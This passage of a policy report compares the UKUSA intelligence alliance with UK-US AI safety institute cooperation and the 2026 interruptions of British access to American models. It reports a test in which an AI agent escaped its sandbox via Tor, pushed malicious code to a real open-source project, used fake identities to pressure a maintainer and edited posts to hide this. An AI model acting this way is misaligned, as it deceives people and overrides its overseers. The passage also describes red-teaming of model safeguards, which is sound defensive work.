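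Neither Britain nor the United States could work on communications intelligence with a third country, or even reveal that their agreement existed, unless the other consented. A separate General Security Agreement of 1961 covered classified information of every kind and barred a government that received it from releasing it to a third government without the supplier's approval. Privacy International believes this agreement is still in force in amended form. If so, Britain would need American permission to show France or Germany any classified findings about AI models that it receives from American officials.

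The agencies also built shared procedures. NSA's *Appendix A to British-U.S. C.I. Agreement* (1946) sets out common rules on security and on who may see the material. GCHQ and the NSA ran dedicated communication lines with common encryption. Each country posted a senior liaison officer to the other, and liaison officers normally had unrestricted access to the sections that produced intelligence, except those holding material exempt from exchange. Specialists could work inside the other country's units. The two directors settled technical matters by letter, and in 1956 officials decided not to "over-formalise" the arrangement.

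The weakest clause in the intelligence agreement let either side terminate the whole agreement at any time by giving notice, which made it much easier to leave than the 1958 nuclear treaty. Legal force therefore cannot explain why intelligence sharing lasted.

### From two members to five

The 1946 agreement continued a wartime arrangement. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* lists agreements on intercepted communications that the US War Department made with the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park in June 1943. The British took the lead on German and Italian military codes and the Americans on Japanese ones. Each side was already reading enemy messages that the other needed, so both would have lost intelligence if the cooperation had ended.

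Canada joined the agreement in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). Even before Commonwealth countries became parties, the agreement restricted American dealings with them. The Americans could deal with Australia and New Zealand only through London or with its approval, and had to hear British views before completing any arrangement with Canada. Britain therefore offered the United States a network of other countries' listening posts as well as its own codebreakers. Britain's AI partnerships don't make it an intermediary, because any government can approach Washington or an American developer directly.

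The smaller members contribute partly through geography. Canada's Arctic stations were close to the Soviet Union, and New Zealand is well placed to listen to the South Pacific. Australia hosts Pine Gap, a jointly operated base near Alice Springs from which the United States controls satellites that can intercept phone calls and radio signals. Britain had stations in Cyprus and, until 1997, Hong Kong. The United States could not reproduce these locations by spending more, so the sites were much harder to replace than a skilled workforce.

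Allied linguists and analysts are also useful, even if they can do nothing the Americans cannot, because intercepts can pile up faster than one country's staff can read them. In the 1950s the Australian agency was a joint organisation with British and New Zealand staff, and GCHQ directed its technical work. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had to accept the British security rules before they could take part.

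Britain gets a great deal in return. In a tribunal judgment on GCHQ's work, Mr Justice Burton cites the British government's statement that intelligence from foreign governments makes up "a significant proportion" of what its services hold on terrorists and serious criminals. The statement covers all foreign governments, but in it the British government describes its relationship with the American government as particularly close.

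### Kissinger's order of 1973

The most serious dispute between the two original members began over Europe. Britain had just joined the European Economic Community, and the prime minister, Edward Heath, insisted on consulting his new partners about relations with Washington. In the summer of 1973 the British briefed other European governments on talks with the Americans but were reluctant to tell the Americans what they had said in those briefings.

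The Office of the Historian's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between President Nixon and the President’s Assistant* records Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, telling him on 9 August that he was cutting the British off from special intelligence. Kissinger said the United States could not trust the British with a special relationship if they were going to share everything with the Europeans. He planned to describe the move as a general review of liaison and to have the heads of the intelligence agencies carry it out instead of the White House.

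The threat alarmed London. Bill Bonsall, the new director of GCHQ, flew to Washington, according to Air Mail's *The Real Special Relationship*, a review of Michael Smith's history of the two countries' secret services. But the CIA and the NSA largely ignored the order, according to Middle East Eye's *British diplomats probed Kissinger on possible use of force against Saudis*. A complete break would have required the agencies to dismantle arrangements their own work depended on.

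Heath also had a way to respond. When war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours in October, the Americans wanted to fly spy aircraft from bases in Britain and Cyprus, and he heavily restricted the flights. The quarrel ended in the summer of 1974, according to a University of Warwick summary of research by the historian Richard Aldrich. By then Heath had lost an election and Harold Wilson's government was repairing relations with Washington.

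Kissinger's prediction to Nixon that the Europeans would be "on their knees" by the end of the year proved wrong. "Kissinger and the Diplomacy of Coercive Linkage" (*Diplomatic History*, 2013) finds that Washington repeatedly used intelligence and nuclear cooperation to push Britain towards policies the US preferred, with mixed results, and that the approach ultimately failed to achieve Kissinger's aims.

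The alliance gave Britain little say over American decisions in the same crisis. In late October Nixon put American forces on worldwide alert, including those stationed in Britain. Heath learned of it from news reports several hours later, while sitting in the House of Commons, according to The Irish Times' *Heath angry at Nixon over nuclear threat to Soviets*. Although Britain belonged to the closest intelligence partnership in the world, its only real influence that autumn came from controlling airfields.

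The quarrel is also a warning for Britain if it wants to work with France and Germany on AI while keeping its American access. Kissinger complained that Britain might take what it learned in Washington and "market" it in Europe. An American official could make the same complaint about findings from an unreleased model.

### New Zealand after the ship ban

New Zealand's break lasted much longer. David Lange's Labour government, elected in 1984, barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from the country's ports. Early in 1985 it turned away an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, because Washington would neither confirm nor deny that the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States sharply reduced the intelligence it gave New Zealand, and in 1986 it suspended its security obligations under their defence treaty. New Zealand's parliament passed the ban into law in 1987.

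Even then, New Zealand was not cut off completely. It lost many American reports and most military contact, but its signals agency stayed in the network and continued to collect for it, opening a new satellite interception station at Waihopai in 1989. The other members still wanted coverage of the South Pacific, which they would have lost by closing the channel altogether.

Full intelligence sharing did not return until about 2009. New Zealand never repealed the law that had caused the dispute, but American priorities changed, especially after the attacks of September 2001. New Zealand recovered its position by helping the United States with a new priority, sending special forces to Afghanistan.

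Britain's quarrel with the Americans ended within a year or so, while New Zealand's lasted more than two decades. The causes differed, since Britain's was over Heath's diplomatic style and New Zealand's was over a policy that Lange's government made law. But Britain also had far more that the Americans needed immediately. A middle power that contributes little can stay in an alliance through a serious dispute, but it may wait a long time for normal treatment.

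### The April 2024 memorandum

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, signed the memorandum between their AI safety institutes on 1 April 2024. The Financial Times interviewed Donelan that day and described the partnership as modelled on the one between GCHQ and the NSA, in an article that Ars Technica republished as *US, UK ink AI pact modeled on intel sharing agreements* (2024). SiliconANGLE (2024) attributed the comparison to Donelan, but the Financial Times article does not quote her making it, so it is uncertain how seriously either government meant it. Donelan told TIME that she expected Britain and the United States to be "the real driving force" in a future network of institutes.

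The British testers had a connection to intelligence because they drew on the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. But in 1943 two working organisations agreed to exchange what they were already producing, whereas in April 2024 the American institute had not yet begun its work.

According to the UK government's published summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes "intend" to carry out joint testing and research and will "explore" staff exchanges. The only joint test it mentions is on a publicly accessible model. The institutes would also share information across their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

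The main difference from the intelligence alliance is that a safety institute's contract with a developer determines what the institute may tell a foreign government about an unreleased model. The AI Security Institute announced shared access to models, but the government's summary does not include it.

| | UKUSA Agreement (1956 text) | AI memorandum (2024 summary) |
|---|---|---|
| Default sharing | Nearly everything, continuously and without request | The institutes intend to share information |
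| Exceptions | Partner must agree for intercepts; notice is enough for methods | Whatever laws, regulations or contracts prevent |
| Third parties | No dealings without the partner's consent | Both sides plan similar agreements with other countries |
| Legal force | Not a treaty; either side can end it on notice | A statement of intentions |
| Who owns the material | The governments that collect it | Companies own the models; institutes own their tests |
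| Length of practice | Since 1946, after wartime cooperation | Since 2024 |

The two arrangements treat third parties differently because their purposes differ. Intelligence loses its value if the target learns about it, so the intelligence partners kept others out. The institutes wanted other countries to adopt their methods, and the memorandum committed both governments to work with others on international standards. A general ban on sharing would have defeated that aim. But without a ban, American officials and companies can be less sure where a sensitive finding might end up.

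The two governments restated the partnership in September 2025 in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*. Under it, the two institutes, by then renamed, would work towards best practice in measuring AI models, improve understanding of the most advanced ones and exchange staff. The memorandum creates no legal obligations and commits no money. Either government can leave by giving written notice, by default 180 days in advance, which is longer than the UKUSA Agreement requires.

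A less noticed clause is more worrying for Britain. The technology memorandum takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a wider British-American trade deal, which ties cooperation between testers to trade disputes over other matters, such as food standards. Kissinger had to improvise a link between intelligence and Britain's European policy, whereas the two governments wrote this link into the memorandum.

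Britain has made similar agreements with other members of the alliance. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) sets out a May 2024 agreement with Canada to create a staff secondment scheme and share priority access to British computing power. The Australian government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes a third agreement, signed in May 2026, to share expertise and do joint research. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time. None of these texts contains a rule like UKUSA's that material is shared without a request.

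### The Five Eyes turn to AI

The alliance has also addressed AI, mainly as a threat to computer security. On 22 June 2026 the heads of its cyber agencies published a joint warning, the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026). They expected frontier models to exceed what industry anticipated and to transform both attack and defence, on a timeline of months rather than years.

They addressed the statement to business leaders, advising companies to disconnect systems that need not be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software and rehearse for attacks. The agency heads conceded that none of these actions was new, and they made no promise about access to the models. Earlier that month, the Trump administration had blocked foreign nationals from using Fable, one of Anthropic's models (The Guardian, *AI models that can take down governments and business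 months away*, 2026). The ban appears to cover citizens of the four countries whose officials signed the warning with the Americans.

Two months later, the five countries' home affairs and security ministers did discuss access when they met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. Their communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), commits them to work with industry on shared security priorities, including "enabling timely access to frontier models". The ministers also discussed which characteristics of a model might require additional government scrutiny, and compared lessons from national exercises that simulated AI emergencies.

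Both passages are weaker than they first appear. The ministers tied access to "secure innovation" and cyber security, which suggests they had in mind using models for defence more than testing them before release. They set no deadline and did not say what "timely" meant. As for scrutiny, they reported only a discussion. They did not agree a list of characteristics or promise to produce one. Within about a month the White House had asked two developers to withhold new models from British testers, so the commitment offered little protection.

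Still, the meeting could be useful. If the five governments agreed on what makes a model dangerous enough to examine, a developer would face one set of questions instead of five. The ministers are also better suited to that work than the cyber agencies, because they can propose laws. Their *Five Country Ministerial 2024 Communique* (UK government, 2024) already had a section on the national security risks of AI, but two years of meetings had not produced a shared procedure.

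### Why intelligence sharing lasted

Sharing intelligence by default probably did the most to protect the alliance from politicians. When sharing is routine, someone must order it to stop, and many people must then carry out that order against their own interests. Kissinger's instruction ran into this problem. AI testing lacks this protection because a company must decide to hand over each new model. In September 2026 the White House only had to ask two private firms to wait, rather than persuade the NSA to abandon a partner it relied on. Neither firm had a duty to Britain that would have given it grounds to refuse.

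Two-way exchange mattered almost as much in the intelligence alliance. The NSA used intelligence that GCHQ and the smaller agencies collected from places where it could not easily listen itself. British testers produce results American officials can use, but the models all come from the United States. If the exchange stopped, Britain would lose its insight into frontier AI, while the United States would lose a second assessment of its models.

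A third difference is harder to fix by drafting a better agreement. The intelligence alliance studies the secrets of countries outside it, so both partners were glad when GCHQ decoded a Soviet message. UK AISI tests American models, and when it finds a dangerous flaw, the result may embarrass a company that Washington regards as a national asset or delay a product the administration wants on sale. American officials therefore have a reason to limit what British testers see, which NSA directors did not have when sharing Soviet traffic.

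The AI agreements resemble the intelligence alliance more closely in law and personal contact. Neither intelligence sharing nor AI testing needed a treaty, because Congress had passed no law like the McMahon Act to forbid it. Researchers in the two institutes know each other, publish together and use some of the same software. Specialists in the early alliance also formed habits of working together before their governments had settled the details. But the wartime codebreakers spent years in each other's offices, while the institutes have mostly promised to explore or pursue exchanges.

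Some AI work could already follow the intelligence alliance's approach. The institutes own their testing methods and software, and the cyber agencies own what they learn about attacks, so they can share these without a developer's consent. They can also share tests on open-weight Chinese models, which neither government has a commercial reason to protect. The institutes could agree to exchange all of this without waiting for requests, tell each other when they withhold something, and post staff to each other's teams to use it. This would give them the routine that made the intelligence alliance hard to stop, but for models some months behind the American frontier. British ministers most want to know about models that American companies have not yet released.

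## How secure is access to American models? The interruptions of 2026

British testers' access to American models was in doubt twice in 2026. In June the US government cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's strongest models for 18 days. In September the White House asked two developers to withhold new models from UK AISI specifically. Access returned both times, and supporters and critics of the partnership each cite both episodes as evidence for their side.

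### Eighteen days in June

In April Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos Preview, the first version of its model with strong hacking abilities, so that they could repair their own software. It called the programme Project Glasswing. In early June it extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, as Winter-Levy and colleagues recount. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the announcement came on 2 June, the day the White House published an executive order on advanced AI. The order asked developers to voluntarily show new models to the American government up to 30 days before release.

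On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, to the general public. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and no way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

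The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit them, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The order also cut off some National Security Agency analysts from Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

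Over the weekend of 13 and 14 June, Britain, then led by Keir Starmer, lobbied the White House for an exemption from the ban. A source close to Trump said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Insiders thought Trump was more likely to lift the ban for everyone than to exempt one country, and they were roughly right.

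On 15 June Anthropic met Commerce Department officials and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fortune (2026) reported no change for Fable 5. All the approved organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Around the same time OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a few "trusted partners", reportedly because the government had asked. The administration later dropped that restriction as well.

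Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced. Mythos 5 returned more slowly because Anthropic was still working out with the government which foreign partners could use it.

### Did British testers keep their access?

It is uncertain whether UK AISI kept using the models while everyone else was locked out, which would have been the clearest sign of special treatment. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to test both models before release. The minister agreed that the models were now unavailable worldwide, but did not say whether the institute was an exception.

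UK AISI probably lost access, because the order applied to every foreign national and Anthropic said it was removing access for all users. UK AISI might have kept the older Mythos Preview, which it had tested in April. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* names two companies that kept it, Dragos and Cisco Systems, but their cases are weak evidence of whether a British government laboratory did.

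The order in which access came back is better evidence. American organisations regained it first, and UK AISI was running tests on Mythos 5 in July. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing before the ban but then learned that it would not get access, according to Outlook Business. It began testing Mythos 5 only on 10 September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Skill may explain some of UK AISI's lead of about two months over ENISA. So may its existing working arrangement with Anthropic, which ENISA lacked.

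Some peers asked why Britain depended on American models at all. The minister answered with a version of the scarce-assets approach, a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware meant to give Britain "technologies that no one else can do without". The plan would take years and did nothing for the hospitals and banks that had just lost Fable 5.

### Was it an export?

Lutnick's department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to send Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The department sends such letters without first consulting the public. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

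Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, finds it odd that the department cited a regulation on military intelligence, which covers users from a short list of countries including Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreigners. The department also cited a clause of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

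The larger difficulty is that people who use Fable 5 never receive the model. They send questions over the internet and get answers, while the model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but they have treated cloud computing as a service they do not cover. The government could reply that a user who asks enough questions can train a copy from the answers. Lawfare called the legal framework at least "facially plausible". One company sued on 23 June, but Anthropic and the government ended the dispute by negotiation a week later, so the government could still use the theory in future.

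For an ally, the form of the order mattered as much as its legality. The licence requirement applied to Anthropic. The British government was not a party to it and in practice could only lobby.

### From orders to requests

The executive order of 2 June expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models, but the events of the next six weeks gave reason to doubt that.

In return for the lifting of controls, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing its current and future models, and report malicious activity. It also agreed to pre-release testing by the government and set aside computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back. Spencer Fane points out that the department's letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. In his July testimony,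 Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

By then the government was reportedly choosing users as well. Anthropic had decided who joined Glasswing, and OpenAI had decided who joined a similar programme called Daybreak. On 17 July CNBC reported that both lists now needed government approval. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, contrasts this with the White House's description of the programme as voluntary.

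This changed the arrangement UK AISI had relied on since 2023, because a developer's willingness was no longer enough. A company that has seen a rival's best products become unavailable in one evening has a strong reason to agree to a request, even one with no legal force. This is an inference about motives, but it fits what Anthropic did in September.

### The G7's "trusted partners"

In June, allied governments tried to make access more stable. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met at Évian in France a few days after the order. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported on 18 June that they had discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced models. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, because so many important systems had depended on one supplier.

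The phrase "trusted partners" already had a meaning in American policy. Under the order of 2 June, developers and federal officials together identify trusted partners who may see a model early, after the government has seen it. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. A G7 scheme with the same design would have left the most important decisions in Washington.

The scheme does not seem to have got that far. RUSI says that the European leaders' meeting with Trump and the heads of AI companies was inconclusive and did not deal with the June order. Chatham House adds that, even if the scheme had worked, it would have given countries outside the circle more reason to fear falling behind on cyber security.

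A scheme to protect a country like Britain would have to settle who qualifies, how soon they receive a model after American testers do, and who can suspend the arrangement. The EU's AI Act provides part of this by giving the EU's AI Office published powers to demand information and evaluate models. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to open up to the office because it is a regulator.

### The hold of September

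On 1 September, six days after the Five Eyes ministers promised to work towards "timely access", Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations" but not to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported about ten days later that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that British officials feared American companies were turning protectionist.

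The government was careful in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The spokesperson added that no country could tackle these risks alone.

Trump met Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, at the United Nations on 22 September. The same day, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, Cairncross's office in the White House, had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September, and UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's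 model.

An unnamed official said the administration wanted to make American systems secure before partners saw the models, an account repeated by Reuters in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes some sense, because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them. But while that is a reason for a short delay, it is a weak one for leaving British testers out until after launch.

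According to Stan, the official also told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies", and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. UK AISI had tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, so the claim about the policy can be true only if the Americans were to test first and the British second, with both finishing before launch. Under such a policy, the British have no time to test before launch if the Americans finish close to that date. That seems to have happened with the models of 22 September, although it is not certain that OpenAI complied with the request. British testers could then use the public versions like any other customer, with the safeguards on.

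### Why Washington changed its mind

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give Britain early access to models without getting into trouble with the White House, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies commented immediately, but within weeks the British government confirmed that its scientists were testing the latest models.

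The hold may have lasted longer than the usual figure of 17 days, which is the time between two newspaper reports. Anthropic was already withholding Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 40 days before the reversal, and said then that it was coordinating with the American government on who else could have access.

Only one explanation for the reversal has any reporting behind it. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, passes on the Telegraph's account, which credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Lobbying may well have helped. But a British government has an obvious interest in this version of events, and the prime minister's own lobbying had failed in June. Something else must have been different in October, and here the explanations are guesswork:

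- American testers may simply have finished. If the official's stated reason was the real one, the hold on those particular models would have ended anyway.
- Trump may have been softening towards AI safety in general. Reuters read the change this way, and two days earlier his new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents.
- American officials or developers may have missed the British results. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

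The last of these matters most to the case for technical partnership, because it would mean that Britain had leverage, but it also has the least support. Neither Reuters nor Butcher mentions a developer or an American official asking for the British testers back.

Whatever the reason, the 2026 reversal was easy because the White House only had to withdraw a request. After the McMahon Act, by contrast, Britain had to wait for Congress to change the law.

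### The sceptic's reading and the partner's

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". He thinks any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes that need early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, describes the institute's access as patronage, dependent on the goodwill of the companies and perhaps of the American government. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the administration insists no supplier should be able to cut the US government off from AI it relies on, yet in June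 it made Anthropic cut off allied governments in the same way.

A supporter of the partnership can answer that the June order was not aimed at Britain, since it also shut out Americans and part of the NSA. In September OpenAI supplied one model while Anthropic withheld another, which does not look like a settled policy of exclusion. The hold ended within weeks, and no British concession has come to light. The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan was due to say in a speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

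The supporter is probably right that Washington has not decided to shut Britain out, but the sceptic is right about security of access. Britain had no right to the access it lost in either episode, and its quick return does not make up for tests that never happened. Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five models between 1 and 22 September, not counting GPT-6 Astra, which the British tested. The British missed testing at least one of the five before launch, and possibly all of them. After the news about Mythos 5.1, The Next Web suggested watching the next launch to see whether that model was an exception. Politico's report suggests it was not, because within two weeks the British also missed testing Anthropic's next model before launch. The White House then changed its mind.

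### What would settle the matter

One answer would be a written guarantee that lets the Americans go first but still protects the British. It could, for example, give American agencies a fixed number of days, promise allied institutes a turn before launch, and require any suspension to have a stated reason and an end date. It would have to bind the developers as well as the White House, since the developers hold the models. Nothing in the administration's conduct suggests that it wants to limit itself in this way. Even when it settled with Anthropic, an American company, it kept full discretion to start again.

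Access that survived another dispute between Britain and the United States would also be better evidence of security than an untested guarantee. Burnham's push for a G20 agreement on AI could cause such a dispute, because Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. Trade could cause another, since the two governments have tied their technology memorandum to it. A third could be over Britain's rules for online speech, which have nothing to do with testing. The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested in September that Britain might see American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship".

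If one of these disputes turned bitter and UK AISI still received each new model on time, the partner's reading would become much more convincing. Another hold that ended after more lobbying would count against it, even if the hold were just as short, because it would suggest that American officials had learned to use access as a bargaining chip.

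## Does government testing change what developers do?

Losing early access to models reduces Britain's influence only if its testers had some. The public record shows that developers have fixed flaws that government testers, many of them British, found. It contains no case in which a British finding stopped a release, and most of the evidence about fixes comes from the companies themselves.

### The joint tests of 2024

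In autumn 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart, now CAISI, jointly tested two models before release. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers one of them, which went on sale on 22 October. Each institute had access for "a limited period" and ran its own tests of the model's skills and safeguards. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release.

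The hacking scores were inconclusive. British testers set 47 challenges, 32 of them privately written, and their results suggested a modest advance. The new model solved 36% of the "apprentice" level challenges, against 29% for the best comparison model. American testers set 40 public challenges and found no sign of an advance, since the new model solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes warned that small differences could be noise.

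The result on safeguards was clearer. Both institutes got past the model's protections against harmful requests, and the British testers could do so routinely. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test. The institutes published their results four weeks after the release and reported no change by Anthropic in response. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release.

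OpenAI's o1 followed on 5 December. The version the institutes received had trouble using software tools and lacked some of the protections planned for the public model, so the testers had to adapt their methods to get useful results. US AISI found that o1 solved 18 of the 40 public challenges, four more than any comparison model. Published accounts of the British tests disagree. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 36% of the apprentice-level tasks and the best comparison model 46%, but the fuller technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), puts both at 46%.

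OpenAI acknowledged the tests in its release document but wrote that the results were "not included in this report", so customers who read it on release day learned that governments had tested the model but not what they had found. Neither institute published its o1 results until 18 December.

British testers withheld their biology results for both models, possibly for good security reasons. As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether the most sensitive part of the work led to any changes.

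### British software in American tests

The o1 test did lead to one documented change, on the American side. The American institute used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that Stanford researchers had published with their own code. It modified Cybench to run on Inspect, the testing software Britain had made public that April. This meets a fairly strict test of influence because the Americans chose the British tool over a working alternative.

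UK AISI has since released companion tools for isolating AI agents during tests and analysing records of what the agents did. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the industry standard if the government keeps paying for it. They also expect British testing firms to benefit, because the firms could hire people already trained on the same software.

Inspect shapes how people run tests but does not determine what counts as a dangerous result. Two governments could use it on the same model, get the same score and disagree about whether the developer should act.

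### What the companies fixed in 2025

By 2025 government testers had moved from short pre-launch tests to months of work on safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both described this work on 12 September 2025.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May and continued through the July launch of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and the August launch of GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave UK AISI unfinished versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let UK AISI read the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous requests.

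UK AISI looked for methods that would defeat the safeguards across many different requests. It filed more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, fix how it enforced its rules, and retrain its monitors. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a method that worked across many requests took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

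CAISI did similar security work on ChatGPT Agent and found two flaws that a skilled attacker could have combined with another technique to take control of the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI has less money than its British counterpart, yet this is the most precisely documented fix, which weakens the claim that American developers need British testers specifically.

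Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes comparable access. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic let both institutes test several versions of its classifiers, AI filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The institutes also received internal documents, the filters' live scores and models with no protection. The teams were in contact daily at critical times.

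The testers found several ways to disguise a harmful request so that the filters missed it. Anthropic patched some of these, and one led it to restructure its safeguards. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the testers found, which institute found each one, or which ones they found before release.

Anthropic's redesign of its safeguard is the best evidence that government testing changes what a developer builds. A company might patch a small flaw to maintain good relations, but it is unlikely to rebuild a safeguard for that reason. Anthropic's staff, or the outside researchers it pays to report flaws, might still have found the problem later. OpenAI also had other testers, and reported more than 5,000 hours of work on its biological safeguards across three testing campaigns. It said that attackers without special access would have struggled to find some of the failures that British testers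 found. Fixing those failures was sensible, but may have prevented less harm than one would expect from the number of reports.

The improvements also did not make the safeguards secure. UK AISI's publications index, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists a February 2026 paper on an automated technique that could break even "the best defended systems".

### Testing Mythos Preview and its rivals

In April 2026 UK AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which found some improvement on individual hacking challenges and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Anthropic had announced about a week earlier that only selected organisations would get the model, so the published results cannot have caused the restriction. They did give other governments a reason to believe Anthropic's claims about the model's power, which might otherwise have seemed like advertising.

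UK AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute took this to mean that the recent gains were not limited to one company's models. Governments need to know that when deciding how quickly to repair their own systems, and neither developer was well placed to establish it.

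British and American testers were still working together in July, a few weeks after the American order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Chinese model that Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to let anyone download by 27 July. The institutes found that the model trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. The result could inform decisions by both governments, but there is no sign that Moonshot changed anything.

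### The incident of July 2026

UK AISI's most widely noticed finding came from a test that went wrong. Between 25 and 28 July, it was comparing two simulated computer networks in 122 runs, in which seven models tried to retrieve protected data from them. As was standard practice at the time, the testers had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left internet access open so that the models could download tools.

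On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. The agent had researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

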